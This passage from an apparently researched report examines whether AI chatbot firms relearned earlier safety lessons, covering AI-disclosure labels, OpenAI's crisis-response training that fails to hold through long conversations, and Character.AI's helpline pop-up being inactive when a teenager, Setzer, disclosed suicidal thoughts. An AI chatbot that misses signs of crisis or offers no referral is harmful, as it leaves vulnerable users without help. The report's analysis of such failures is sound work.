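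Disclosure counts as a rediscovered lesson. Character.AI labelled its chats before any of these laws required it to, but no known document traces the label to Duplex, the hobbyists or ELIZA. The older warning about seeming human comes closest to being a lesson that was set aside. Shazeer and De Freitas had put their names to a version of it before founding a company based on human-like characters. Shazeer's remark about brand risk explains why they left Google's caution behind, but not why they discounted this danger.

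The available evidence suggests that OpenAI also rediscovered how to respond to people in crisis rather than learning it from phone assistants, since the company did not mention them when it described its training for such cases. OpenAI had the practice but failed to make it last through a long conversation, which is different from forgetting it.

Character.AI's missing helpline is the strongest example in this report of a forgotten lesson. Miner and colleagues had described helpline referrals in a leading medical journal eight years before Setzer's death, and Meta had built a canned reply about self-harm into BlenderBot 3 in 2022. When Setzer told Character.AI's chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, the helpline pop-up was not active, and the company is not known to have given a reason. This does not prove that a helpline number would have saved him.
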